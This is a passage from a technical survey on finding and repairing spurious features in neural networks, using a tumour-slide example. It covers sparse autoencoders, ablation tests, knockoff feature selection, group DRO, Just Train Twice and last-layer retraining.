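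GPT-4o-mini automatically described that feature as responding to sections highlighting "key features or attributes of items or concepts". People tend to put such content in bold, but the description omits the formatting itself. The asterisks that mark bold text were obvious in the example texts, but an engineer who relied on the description might have mistaken the feature for a legitimate sign of quality.

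*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also applies sparse autoencoders to reward models and finds a pattern in the features that indicates when a model's preferences are unstable.

#### Features that merge

The sparsity penalty can make a spurious feature harder to find by favouring a single feature that combines it with a real one. Suppose that purple stain and tumour cells each add a vector of length 1 to the activations, at right angles to each other. With a separate feature for each, a purple tumour slide activates both at strength 1, and the penalty is 2λ_s. A single feature pointing halfway between them needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ_s. Almost all purple slides in the laboratory's collection show tumours, so the penalty favours one feature for "purple tumour". Separate features would improve the reconstruction mainly on the 20 exceptions.

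Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that the features an autoencoder learns depend on its training data and may function differently on other data. They cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers found using chat conversations, which did not carry over to ordinary web text. The tumour laboratory should therefore train its autoencoder on a more balanced collection if it can, for instance by adding recoloured slides.

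Training the autoencoder again may also produce different features. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) cites several studies in which this happened. A candidate feature is more credible if it appears in several training runs.

#### Comparison with simpler methods

When the suspected feature is known, recent results favour simple probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from activations. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) found that probes trained on language models' original activations did better on data from outside the training distribution than probes trained on sparse-autoencoder features. Training the autoencoders with masking narrowed the gap but did not close it. The masked autoencoders also matched or outperformed ordinary ones on a test of removing spurious correlations.

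*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and sparse autoencoders both fail at compositional generalisation, which means handling familiar properties in new combinations. If nearly all of an engineer's examples were purple tumour slides or pink healthy ones, a purple healthy slide would be a new combination.

A sparse autoencoder can also pick up a spurious feature in the engineer's own labels. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), Nagilla, Manta and colleagues wanted to find features that distinguished good reasoning from bad. They collected 1,000 highly rewarded and 1,000 poorly rewarded answers and trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

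They measured the separation between the two sets of answers with the silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and near 1 for distinct ones. The score was 0.005 using all features and 0.79 using only the features that best separated the two sets. The second score was expected to be high because they had selected those features using the same answers.

Further checks showed that the two sets differed mainly in whether the answers were complete. Of the highly rewarded answers, 99% had a boxed final result, compared with 69% of the others. A classifier given only the answer's length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed result scored 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary text classifier scored 0.75 on held-out answers without using the model's activations. A general-purpose autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate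 the sets, even after the researchers selected the 50 features that differed most between them.

Nagilla and colleagues ran each experiment once, on small datasets, so the exact figures are uncertain, but their checks are still useful for other problems. Before naming a feature after a sophisticated concept, an engineer should test whether a few simple properties of the input predict the same labels.

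The main reason to use an autoencoder is to find spurious features that nobody suspected, and none of these comparisons measures how often it does so. For a feature that is already suspected, a concept direction takes less work and is at least as reliable. Pretrained autoencoders are available for several language models, but the tumour laboratory would probably have to train its own.

### Testing whether the model uses the feature

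Finding colour in the activations does not show that the model uses it. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network in which one layer separates two kinds of input perfectly, but every weight in the next layer is zero, so both kinds produce the same output. A network whose next layer has nonzero weights could still ignore just the direction that separates them.

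Walker and colleagues suggest analysing gradients instead of activations, because gradients also depend on the later layers. A more direct approach is to change the feature and observe the output.

#### Ablating the direction

To ablate a direction, the engineer removes the differences between slides along it and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1 and ā is the average activation, the new activations are

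a′ = a − ((a − ā) · v̂)v̂.

Every slide now has the same value along v̂, the average. Setting the value to zero instead could produce activations unlike any that arose in training, and that alone might change the output.

Accuracy should be measured by group, because effects in different groups can cancel out. This table gives invented results for a test set with equal numbers of slides in each group.

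| What the model does | Majority groups, before and after | Minority groups, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Uses colour and cells | 99%, 93% | 30%, 93% |
| Uses only colour | 100%, 50% | 0%, 50% |
| Encodes colour but ignores it | 95%, 95% | 95%, 95% |
| Ignores colour, but v̂ also contains signs of cancer | 95%, 70% | 95%, 70% |

The first result is the most informative. Removing colour slightly lowers the model's accuracy on slides where colour had helped and greatly raises it on slides where colour had been misleading. In the second result, the model has no other feature to use, so it gives every slide the same diagnosis and is right half the time.

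The laboratory would need more minority slides to measure this well. With only about four held out, one slide would change the accuracy on them by about 25 percentage points. The laboratory could add recoloured copies of held-out slides to the minority groups.

Sun and colleagues found a pattern like the one in the first row when they set 10 formatting features to zero in six reward models. Their benchmark asks a model to choose the better of two answers. The better answer has more formatting on Easy questions, and the worse answer has more on Hard questions. Average accuracy fell from 88.1% to 83.0% on Easy questions and rose from 46.2% to 53.5% on Hard ones. When both answers had the same formatting, average accuracy fell by only 1.0 percentage point.

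This is good evidence that the reward models used formatting and that the 10 features carried some of the information about it. But the gap between Easy and Hard questions was still 29.5 percentage points, down from 41.9, so the models probably still got information about formatting in other ways.

The same features can matter more in one model than in another. Sun and colleagues applied the features they had found in one reward model to five others built on the same language model. In one of these, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. In another, Hard accuracy rose only from 51.0% to 52.3%. A feature found in one model is therefore worth testing for in a related model, though the related model may not use it to the same extent.

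The researchers also tried a simpler intervention, subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the activations at each layer. Average accuracy dropped to between 47.6% and 59.5%. They conclude that an effective correction requires sparse features, but the comparison is weak evidence for that because they subtracted the same vector from every answer, formatted or not. In a linear network this would shift all the scores equally and leave the preference for formatting unchanged. Holding each answer at the average value along the direction, as in the formula above, would have been a fairer test.

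#### Editing the input

The second test changes only the suspected property in the input and compares the model's outputs before and after. It works even if the engineer hasn't found the right direction or can't access the activations.

For the tumour classifier, the engineer recolours a pink healthy slide purple and measures how much the predicted probability of a tumour changes. The probability would rise from 0.02 to 0.98 if the model used only colour and was at its best logit, and would hardly change if the model used only the cells. An intermediate change would show that the model used both. Recolouring would probably have the largest effect on slides whose cells are hard to read.

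Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this kind of test for text classifiers. One of their tasks is to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" is much more common in contradictions, with an odds ratio of 2.86, but this alone does not show that a model relies on the word. Their method has four main steps:

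1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that checks whether a text has the pattern.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label both in one part of the data and in another part held back for confirmation.
3. For each remaining pattern, the method looks at texts that have it but do not have the label it predicts, and checks whether the classifier still gives them that label unusually often. In the tumour example, these would be purple healthy slides.
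4. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The code confirms the removal, and a second language model checks the meaning. A pattern counts as used if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly.

The researchers tested 10 patterns on two classifiers trained on the same data. BERT relied on 9 of them and RoBERTa on 6. The patterns associated with contradiction did not mislead RoBERTa. On a separate task, classifying reviews as positive or negative, the method found patterns that predicted the label, but the classifier used none of them. One model can therefore use a spurious feature in the data that another does not.

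The count of 9 may be somewhat too high. When a text contained several patterns, the default method removed them together, so part of the effect credited to one pattern could have come from another.

The same problem can occur with any two properties that nearly always appear together. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contains only male doctors, and no other men. A neuron that makes the translation masculine could represent "doctor" or "male", and no example from that data could show which. In the tumour example, every purple slide also came from hospital B's scanner, so a direction that separates the hospitals might capture sharpness or scanner noise as well as stain. The engineer has to edit each property separately to find which one matters.

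Recolouring software could blur the nuclei or leave unnatural edges, and the model might respond to those changes rather than to the colour. One control is to use the same software to recolour pink slides a different shade of pink. If this changes the predictions about as much as recolouring them purple does, the software is probably the cause. A pathologist should also check that recolouring has not changed the diagnosis.

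Sun and colleagues ran a similar test for politeness. They added minor polite phrases to the worse answers, and one reward model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%. The phrases did not improve the answers, so this drop is direct evidence that politeness influenced the scores.

#### Comparing with random directions

Disturbing a network can lower its accuracy even if the disturbance has nothing to do with the suspected feature. To check for this, the engineer repeats the ablation with randomly chosen directions. If the colour direction were no different from 19 random ones, it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest effect. If it does have the largest effect, that is evidence that removing it does more than ordinary damage.

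The engineer should also scale each random change to the same length as the change that removes colour. In a layer with 512 units, a random direction contains on average 1/512 of the variation between slides, or about 0.2%. If the colour direction contains 10%, ablating it moves the activations about seven times as far as ablating a random one. It might then do more damage than the random ablation even if the model ignored colour.

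If removing colour lowers accuracy in every group by about as much as removing random directions does, the test doesn't show whether the model uses colour. If accuracy on the minority groups rises only when the engineer removes colour, general damage to the activations is a poor explanation for the rise.

A test that uses a sparse autoencoder needs another control, because replacing activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction can change the model's output even when no feature is removed. In the first ten layers of Sun and colleagues' reward models, this replacement changed the scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, and the errors were much larger in later layers. The engineer should compare the output from the edited reconstruction with the outputs from both the unedited reconstruction and the original model.

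Ablation and input edits can give conflicting results. If recolouring changes the diagnosis but ablation does not, the model uses colour. In that case, either the engineer ablated the wrong direction or the network also represents colour elsewhere. If ablation changes the diagnosis but careful recolouring does not, the direction probably contains something other than colour.

### How these tests can mislead

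#### Chance discoveries

A search through thousands of features will turn up some that seem related to the label by chance. If an engineer tests 16,384 irrelevant features and accepts any result with less than a 1% probability of arising by chance, about 164 will pass. Thinking of a plausible explanation for each of the top features doesn't rule out chance.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses the problem with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. A copy has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but the procedure generates it without using the labels. Any apparent usefulness of the copy beyond what the real features already provide must therefore be luck. The procedure is as follows:

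1. Generate a knockoff for every feature.
2. Train a classifier to predict the label from the originals and the knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.
3. For each feature, calculate W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|, where β_j is the weight on the original and β̃_j is the weight on its knockoff.
4. Keep the features for which W_j is at least t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies (1 + number of features with W_j ≤ −t) / (number with W_j ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

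For an irrelevant feature, the original and the knockoff are interchangeable, so W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W_j far below zero therefore estimates how many irrelevant features have W_j equally far above zero. A limit of 0.1 means that, on average, at most about 10% of the selected features should be false discoveries.

Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. He tested the 512 features with the highest average activation, out of 32,768 in an autoencoder, and kept 129 at a threshold of 0.158. For 129 features to satisfy the rule, at most 11 can have had a W of −0.158 or lower.

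The guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the real features. Enkhbayar generated them as if the activations followed a normal distribution, but sparse features are zero on many inputs, so the 10% limit is approximate. He also interprets the other 75% of features as noise or spurious correlations. The test doesn't establish this, because a useful feature could miss the threshold if another feature carries the same information or if there is too little data.

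More importantly for finding spurious features, the knockoff procedure tests whether a feature predicts the label, not whether the model uses it. Stain colour would correctly pass, because it does predict the diagnosis in the laboratory's collection. Knockoffs can shorten the list of candidates, but the engineer still has to separate spurious features from core ones and run the ablation and editing tests.

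A simpler safeguard is to confirm candidate features on separate data, as Ravuru and Srivastava do. This also avoids selecting features and measuring their separation on the same examples, the mistake that produced the silhouette score of 0.79 for reasoning. But splitting the tumour collection in half would leave about 10 exceptions in each half, so only large effects would be likely to appear in both.

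#### Parasite features

A direction can pass a causal test even though the model does not use the property the direction seems to represent. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in tests that swap part of one input's activations into another's. Researchers use these swaps to check whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. They often train the direction they swap so that the output changes as it would under that algorithm.

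A hypothetical tumour model bases its diagnosis only on the cells in a slide. One direction in its activations records the slide's colour, with −1 for pink and +1 for purple, but later layers ignore it. The model's diagnostic output equals the value s along a second direction. A pink slide and a purple slide with identical cells therefore have activations (−1, s) and (+1, s).

Suppose the engineer now swaps the two slides' values along a diagonal direction halfway between colour and diagnosis. The slides' activations differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to the pink slide's activations gives (0, s + 1). The output rises by 1, so purple appears to make the model more likely to diagnose a tumour. But if the engineer recolours the pink slide itself purple, its activations become (+1, s) and the output stays the same.

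Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that if one direction separates the inputs by a property, another controls the output, and the activations are sufficiently well separated, a reversible linear transformation can always connect the two directions so that the swapping test succeeds, even if the model itself doesn't connect them. They prove a similar result, under stricter conditions, for transformations that only rotate the activations.

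They first demonstrated this with a false grammatical rule, under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. In the language model Pythia-1B, they trained a transformation that made swapping the subject's gender change the number of the verb. The test succeeded even though no competent English model should follow this rule, so the result had to be misleading.

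The second case was more realistic. When Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers, it might store whether to carry a one to the tens column. Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional part of the activations where a swap changed the tens digit as expected. But removing this part lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional parts left accuracy at an average of 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13. Accuracy was therefore slightly lower than with random removal, but it would have fallen much further if the model needed this part to carry.

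A small drop is not conclusive either, because a network can sometimes compensate for a missing component. Sutter and colleagues therefore also moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the output at each one. In both misleading cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. For a genuine rule, that singular subjects take singular verbs, the two directions could line up.

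The laboratory would be most likely to make this error if it trained a direction to change the diagnosis. Using the average activation difference between purple and pink slides carries less risk, because calculating it does not involve the output. Sutter and colleagues suspect that probes and sparse autoencoders could also combine unrelated directions, but did not test this.

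## Repair by changing the data or the training

If the tests confirm that the tumour model relies on stain colour, the laboratory can change the data so that colour no longer predicts the diagnosis, or keep its slides and change how the network learns from them. Changing the data is more direct but requires slides that the laboratory doesn't have. Changing the training works with existing slides, but most methods need someone to record which group each slide belongs to.

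### Collecting minority examples

To balance the four groups by collecting more data, the laboratory needs 480 more tumour slides from hospital A and 480 more healthy slides from hospital B. Only 2% of hospital A's slides show tumours, so the laboratory would have to check about 24,000 routine slides to find 480. Searching its archive by diagnosis would be much quicker.

Complete balance may not be necessary. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on versions of Waterbirds with the same total number of images but different shares of minority images. The table shows accuracy on minority images in a balanced test set.

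| Minority share of each class in training | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34% | 22% |
| 5% | 78% | 46% |
| 25% | 95% | 74% |
| 50% | 98% | 84% |

Most of the improvement between 5% and 50% had occurred by 25%. If tumour slides behaved similarly, the laboratory could get most of the benefit from about 153 new slides in each minority group instead of 480.

The new slides should come from the same two hospitals. If all the new pink tumour slides came from a third hospital, colour would predict the diagnosis less well, but any trace of that hospital's scanner would now indicate a tumour.

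### Generating minority examples

An image generator can produce rare combinations without data from new patients. In *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, Chegini and Feizi (2023) did this for photographs of objects on unusual backgrounds. They asked ChatGPT where each kind of object seldom appears, and used CLIP to match the model's errors to those backgrounds. They then generated about five pictures for each failure, such as a tench in someone's hand, and retrained the model's last layer on the original and generated pictures, with a separate weight for the generated ones.

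They report an accuracy gain of about 21% on difficult images across 40 models. But the model had misclassified every image they set aside for measuring this, so accuracy started at zero and could only rise. Any retraining that changed which images the model got wrong would also have produced a gain. A fairer test would measure accuracy on all images with unusual backgrounds, including those the model had classified correctly.

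The tumour laboratory has a simpler option, because software can change a slide's stain without inventing any tissue. Adding a recoloured copy of every slide would give 500 slides in each group and an agreement rate of exactly 0.5. However, nearly all the purple healthy slides would be edited copies, while nearly all the purple tumour slides would be originals. If the software left a visible trace, the network could learn that an edited purple slide is healthy, so the laboratory should also recolour the originals slightly, as in the control for the recolouring test. Other differences between the hospitals, such as sharpness, would remain as closely linked to the diagnosis as before.

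### Subsampling and reweighting

If the laboratory can't add slides, it can balance the ones it has. Subsampling discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the examples but gives those in small groups a larger weight in the loss, or draws them more often during training. Both methods need a group label for every training example.

The downside depends on the size of the smallest group. If 80% of the slides are used for training, each minority group has 8 training slides and each majority group has 392.

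| Method | New slides to collect | Slides in training | Different slides in each minority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 0 | 800 | 8 |
| Subsampling | 0 | 32 | 8 |
| Reweighting | 0 | 800 | 8, each with 49 times the weight |
| Collection | 960 | 1,568 | 392 |

Subsampling discards 96% of the training slides. Reweighting keeps them, but stops working once the network has memorised the minority slides, because their loss is then zero and multiplying it by 49 has no effect. Reweighting therefore needs a strong penalty on large network weights or a short training run.

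Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that balancing classes or groups matched the best specialised methods of the time, even when this meant discarding data. A theoretical paper, *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022), gives one reason. It analyses classifiers that place their boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, on data where extreme values are fairly common. Large groups contain more extreme examples, so they push the boundary towards the small groups. Making the groups equal in size reduces this effect.

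Deng and colleagues propose subsampling only at the start of training. Their method, progressive data expansion, trains briefly on a balanced subset and then adds the remaining data in small random batches. In their model of training, the balanced subset doesn't initially push the network towards the spurious feature, so the network starts learning the core feature first. They report worst-group accuracy 2.8 percentage points higher on average than the best earlier method, with training up to ten times faster. The tumour laboratory would start with only 32 slides, which may be too few for the network to learn much about cells.

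Balancing the classes instead of the groups requires no group labels. It can help when one class is rare, as blond hair is in CelebA, but it would change nothing for the laboratory, which already has 500 healthy and 500 tumour slides.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Reweighting fixes the importance of each group in advance. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts it during training according to how badly the network is doing on each group. Its objective is

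min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ), with L_g(θ) = (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and the sum runs over the losses ℓ of those examples. The goal of training is therefore to reduce the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest.

Group DRO removes the incentive to rely on colour alone. The colour-only model with the lowest average loss has a loss of about 0.02 in the majority groups and 3.91 in the minority groups. Group DRO would score it by its worst-group loss of 3.91 instead of its average of 0.098. Under this objective, a colour-only model could do no better than give every slide a probability of 0.5, with a loss of 0.693 in every group. A model would have to use the cells to reduce the loss further.

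Finding the worst group exactly would mean checking all the data at every step. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight q_g for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeat three steps:

1. Take an example from group g and calculate its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), then rescale all the group weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Change the network's weights by −η_θ q_g ∇ℓ, an ordinary training step scaled by the group's weight.

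The constants η_q and η_θ set the step sizes. Suppose all four groups start with a weight of 0.25 and η_q is 0.1. If the model uses only colour, then after one example from each group, each majority group would have a weight of about 0.20 and each minority group about 0.30. The minority groups would keep gaining weight until their losses fell. The extra calculation adds less than 5% to the training time.

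#### The need for strong regularisation

A network that has memorised every slide has a loss near zero in every group, including the worst, so group DRO has nothing left to improve. Regularisation, meaning any restriction that keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly, prevents this. Sagawa and colleagues tried a very strong penalty on large weights and, separately, a short training run. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

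| Training conditions | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Short run | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Under standard conditions, group DRO helped somewhat on Waterbirds and not at all on CelebA. Restrictions that kept the network from fitting every example made ordinary training worse, because such a network fails first on the minority examples, which group DRO prevents.

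A small group can still have a much higher loss on new data than in training. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 percentage points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the engineer chooses. For the tumour slides, this adds seven times as much to a group of 8 as to a group of 392. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, and on CelebA from 86.7% to 87.8%. If C is too large, the model does better on the smaller groups but worse on the larger ones.

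Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and more labels for the validation set. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, adds that it can overfit small groups, which is a serious risk with 8 slides. In 2026, Delzer and Bender tested group DRO under similar conditions, with few images and a very strong spurious correlation, but they applied it to already biased networks instead of training new ones. They found that repairs based on explanations of the model generally did better.

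### Just Train Twice

If nobody has labelled the groups, the model's own errors may indicate which examples are in the minority. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use them as follows:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way, but stop after T passes through the data, before it has memorised the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies into an error set E.
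3. Train a second model from the start, with every example in E repeated k times. This minimises k Σ_E ℓ + Σ_rest ℓ, where the first sum covers the error set and the second covers the other examples.

A first model that relied only on colour would misclassify exactly the 16 minority slides out of 800. With k = 49, the second model would then train on four groups of equal weight, without any colour labels.

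The method needs no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues used them in the validation set to choose T, k and the other settings. It raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. The gain was smaller, from 67.9% to 72.6%, on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. Across these datasets and a fourth, the method closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. Average accuracy was 4.2% lower than that of the best method on each dataset.

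#### When early errors miss the minority

On real data, the error set is much less pure than in the tumour example. On Waterbirds, it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the worst group, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. Over half of the set was waterbirds on water, where the background matches the correct label. The first model misclassified many of these because waterbirds are only 23% of the training data. Removing them from the set lowered the second model's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered the accuracy only to 86.0%, so the mix of groups mattered more than the particular images.

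The method depends on the first model learning the spurious feature well before the core feature, and on stopping training between the two. If training stops too early, the model makes errors of every kind. If training runs too long, the model memorises the minority examples and the error set becomes nearly empty. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes and lower outside that range.

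Some datasets may have no good time to stop training. Early errors do little to identify the groups if the network learns the core feature first, which Deng and colleagues' analysis allows, or learns both features at once, as in the Boolean experiments. On MultiNLI, only 2.2% of the error set belonged to the worst group, which may explain the smaller gain.

Wrong labels are another problem. If 2% of the labels were wrong at random, about 16 of the 800 training slides would have the wrong diagnosis. A colour-only model would appear to misclassify nearly all of them, so labelling mistakes would make up about half of the error set, each repeated 49 times. If colour matched the diagnosis on every slide (an agreement rate of 1), there would be no minority slides to find.

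The closest recent evidence concerns a related method, automatic feature reweighting, which gives each example a weight proportional to exp(−γp). Here p is the first model's probability for the correct label, and γ sets how strongly the weights favour examples with low probabilities. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) attributes the method's success to these weights making the groups more equal without using group labels. This supports the idea behind Just Train Twice but doesn't test that method.

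### Deep feature reweighting

A network that relies on colour may still have learned to recognise tumour cells. In that case, the laboratory can keep most of the network and change only how the last layer combines its features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call this deep feature reweighting, or DFR:

1. Train the whole network on all the training data in the ordinary way.
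2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take held-out examples with equal numbers from each group, and record the activations that the frozen network produces for them.
4. Train a new last layer to predict the label from those activations, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

The method repeats the last two steps with ten random balanced subsets and averages the resulting weights. Only the held-out examples need group labels, and the retraining takes minutes.

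Kirichenko and colleagues checked whether the core features were present by placing the test birds on a plain grey background. A network with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds images scored 93.7% on the grey ones. Even a network trained without any minority images scored 94%, compared with 38.4% on the ordinary images. Both networks had started from ImageNet weights, which probably helped. Qiu and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for birds and backgrounds, which fits this result.

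DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI. These results came from validation sets with plenty of minority examples. Each minority group has only two of the tumour laboratory's 200 held-out slides, so a set balanced across the four groups would contain only eight. Many combinations of several hundred features would fit eight slides perfectly. Averaging over ten subsets would help little, because all ten would contain the same four minority slides. The laboratory could reuse training slides, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out data works significantly better.

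#### Whether balance or retraining does the work

Some later studies reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out data was as imbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues first suspected that training squeezes each class's features together around the majority examples, and that fresh data undoes this. But they found no strong sign of this, even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

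Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately in the training and held-out sets. Retraining the last layer produced significant gains only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set, and did harm when the held-out set was less balanced. At the same ratio, a network with a retrained last layer also performed much like one trained entirely in the ordinary way. They attribute the earlier gains mainly to class balancing and to a Waterbirds validation set that was more balanced than the training set. The tumour laboratory would therefore probably gain nothing by retraining on its usual mix of slides.

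Retraining did have one advantage of its own. When an unsuitable class-balancing method had harmed the original network, retraining with class balancing restored accuracy to that of the best class-balanced network.

#### Spurious information after retraining

DFR changes how the network uses its features without erasing any. To examine the features that remain, Le and colleagues made a heatmap of the image regions that each neuron feeding the last layer responded to. They then scored how much of the highlighted area lay on the spurious feature, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. They used Waterbirds and a set of skin lesion photographs in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions.

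| Network and data | Worst-group accuracy, before and after DFR | Average neuron score, before and after DFR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, skin lesions | 37%, 71% | 0.40, 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46%, 82% | 0.45, 0.42 |
| Vision transformer, skin lesions | 16%, 76% | 0.23, 0.26 |
| Vision transformer, Waterbirds | 66%, 86% | 0.14, 0.14 |

Accuracy rose sharply, but the average score hardly changed. On the skin lesions, DFR set 80% of ResNet-18's last-layer weights to zero, yet the neurons it kept overlapped with the patches about as much as before. Le and colleagues conclude that the new layer combines the neurons to suit balanced data rather than selecting those that respond only to the lesion. The scores have the same weaknesses as heatmaps, but they were similar across two kinds of network and two datasets.

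The remaining colour information need not affect the predictions, but the network could start using it again if someone retrained the last layer on another set of slides in which purple indicated cancer.

DFR also can't supply a core feature that the network never learned or discarded before the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images that combined a handwritten digit with the core feature, a photograph of a car or truck. The digit always matched the label in these images, and a retrained last layer could not recover the core feature well. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, address the loss of features between layers by training the new classifier on features selected from all layers. They report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

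### Whether plainer methods do as well

Simple balancing is nearly as good as group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA but much worse on MultiNLI. In the results Kirichenko and colleagues collected, subsampling trailed group DRO by 2.3 percentage points on Waterbirds, 3.3 on CelebA and 8.8 on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues found a similar pattern for reweighting, which trailed by 3.4 and 5.6 points on the image datasets and did worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI.

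A larger or newer network is a less reliable substitute. Le and colleagues gave five networks the same ordinary training and measured worst-group accuracy.

| Network | Waterbirds | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 46% | 37% |
| ResNet-50 | 63% | 22% |
| ResNeXt | 70% | 42% |
| ViT-B/16 | 65% | 16% |
| DeiT | 66% | 12% |

All four alternatives to ResNet-18 did better on Waterbirds, but only one did better on the skin lesions. None matched ResNet-18 after DFR, which reached 82% on Waterbirds and 71% on the skin lesions. All five models were pretrained on the same ImageNet collection, so the comparison doesn't show what stronger pretraining would add. Qiu and colleagues found that pretrained networks are less sensitive to the agreement rate, which suggests that stronger pretraining could help.

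Delzer and Bender cite five independent comparisons of methods, which often gave mixed results and sometimes found that ordinary training matched or beat the leading specialised repairs. They do not say how often ordinary training did this well.

### Choosing settings on a biased validation set

Engineers must choose settings for every method here, such as the strength of a penalty or when to stop training. They usually try several values and keep the one that scores best on validation data. If that data contains the same spurious correlation as the training data, choosing by overall accuracy favours settings that leave the model relying on colour.

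When Liu and colleagues chose the settings for Just Train Twice by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group test accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Ordinary training with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy did better than this second version, at 72.6% and 47.2%. A method that needs no group labels for training may therefore still need them for validation. Idrissi and colleagues likewise concluded that group labels matter more for choosing between models than for training them.

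Labels alone don't solve the problem if the minority groups are tiny. With two validation slides in each minority group, measured worst-group accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100% for any model that does well on the majority groups. Suppose one setting has a true accuracy of 90% in both minority groups and another has 60%. The worse setting would match or beat the better one about a third of the time, and trying more settings would make it more likely that a poor one scores 100% by chance.

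Delzer and Bender deliberately kept the strong spurious correlation in their validation sets and found that the shortage of minority examples made both tuning and model selection unreliable. Many published results avoid this difficulty because their validation sets contain plenty of minority examples. Delzer and Bender argue that earlier evaluations overestimated how well the repairs would work in practice.

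Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using group-labelled data to improve the model as well as to tune it, so the laboratory could use any new minority slides for both. For DFR, they choose the penalty on half of the validation data and then retrain the last layer on all of it. The laboratory would still need separate slides for a final test. With 50 test slides in each minority group, an accuracy of 80% in one group would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a model that uses cells from one that uses only colour, but not to rank two good repairs.

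## Repair guided by what was found inside the model

Once internal analysis has linked colour to a direction or a set of features, the laboratory can delete colour from the activations, penalise the network for responding to it, or use the network's mistakes to generate the slides that the collection lacks. Several of these repairs work even when colour matches the diagnosis on every training slide. Subsampling and reweighting can't be used in that case because they need slides where the two don't match.

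### Removing a concept direction

Projection makes the ablation test a permanent part of the model. At one layer, the engineer replaces each slide's activations a with

a′ = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz.

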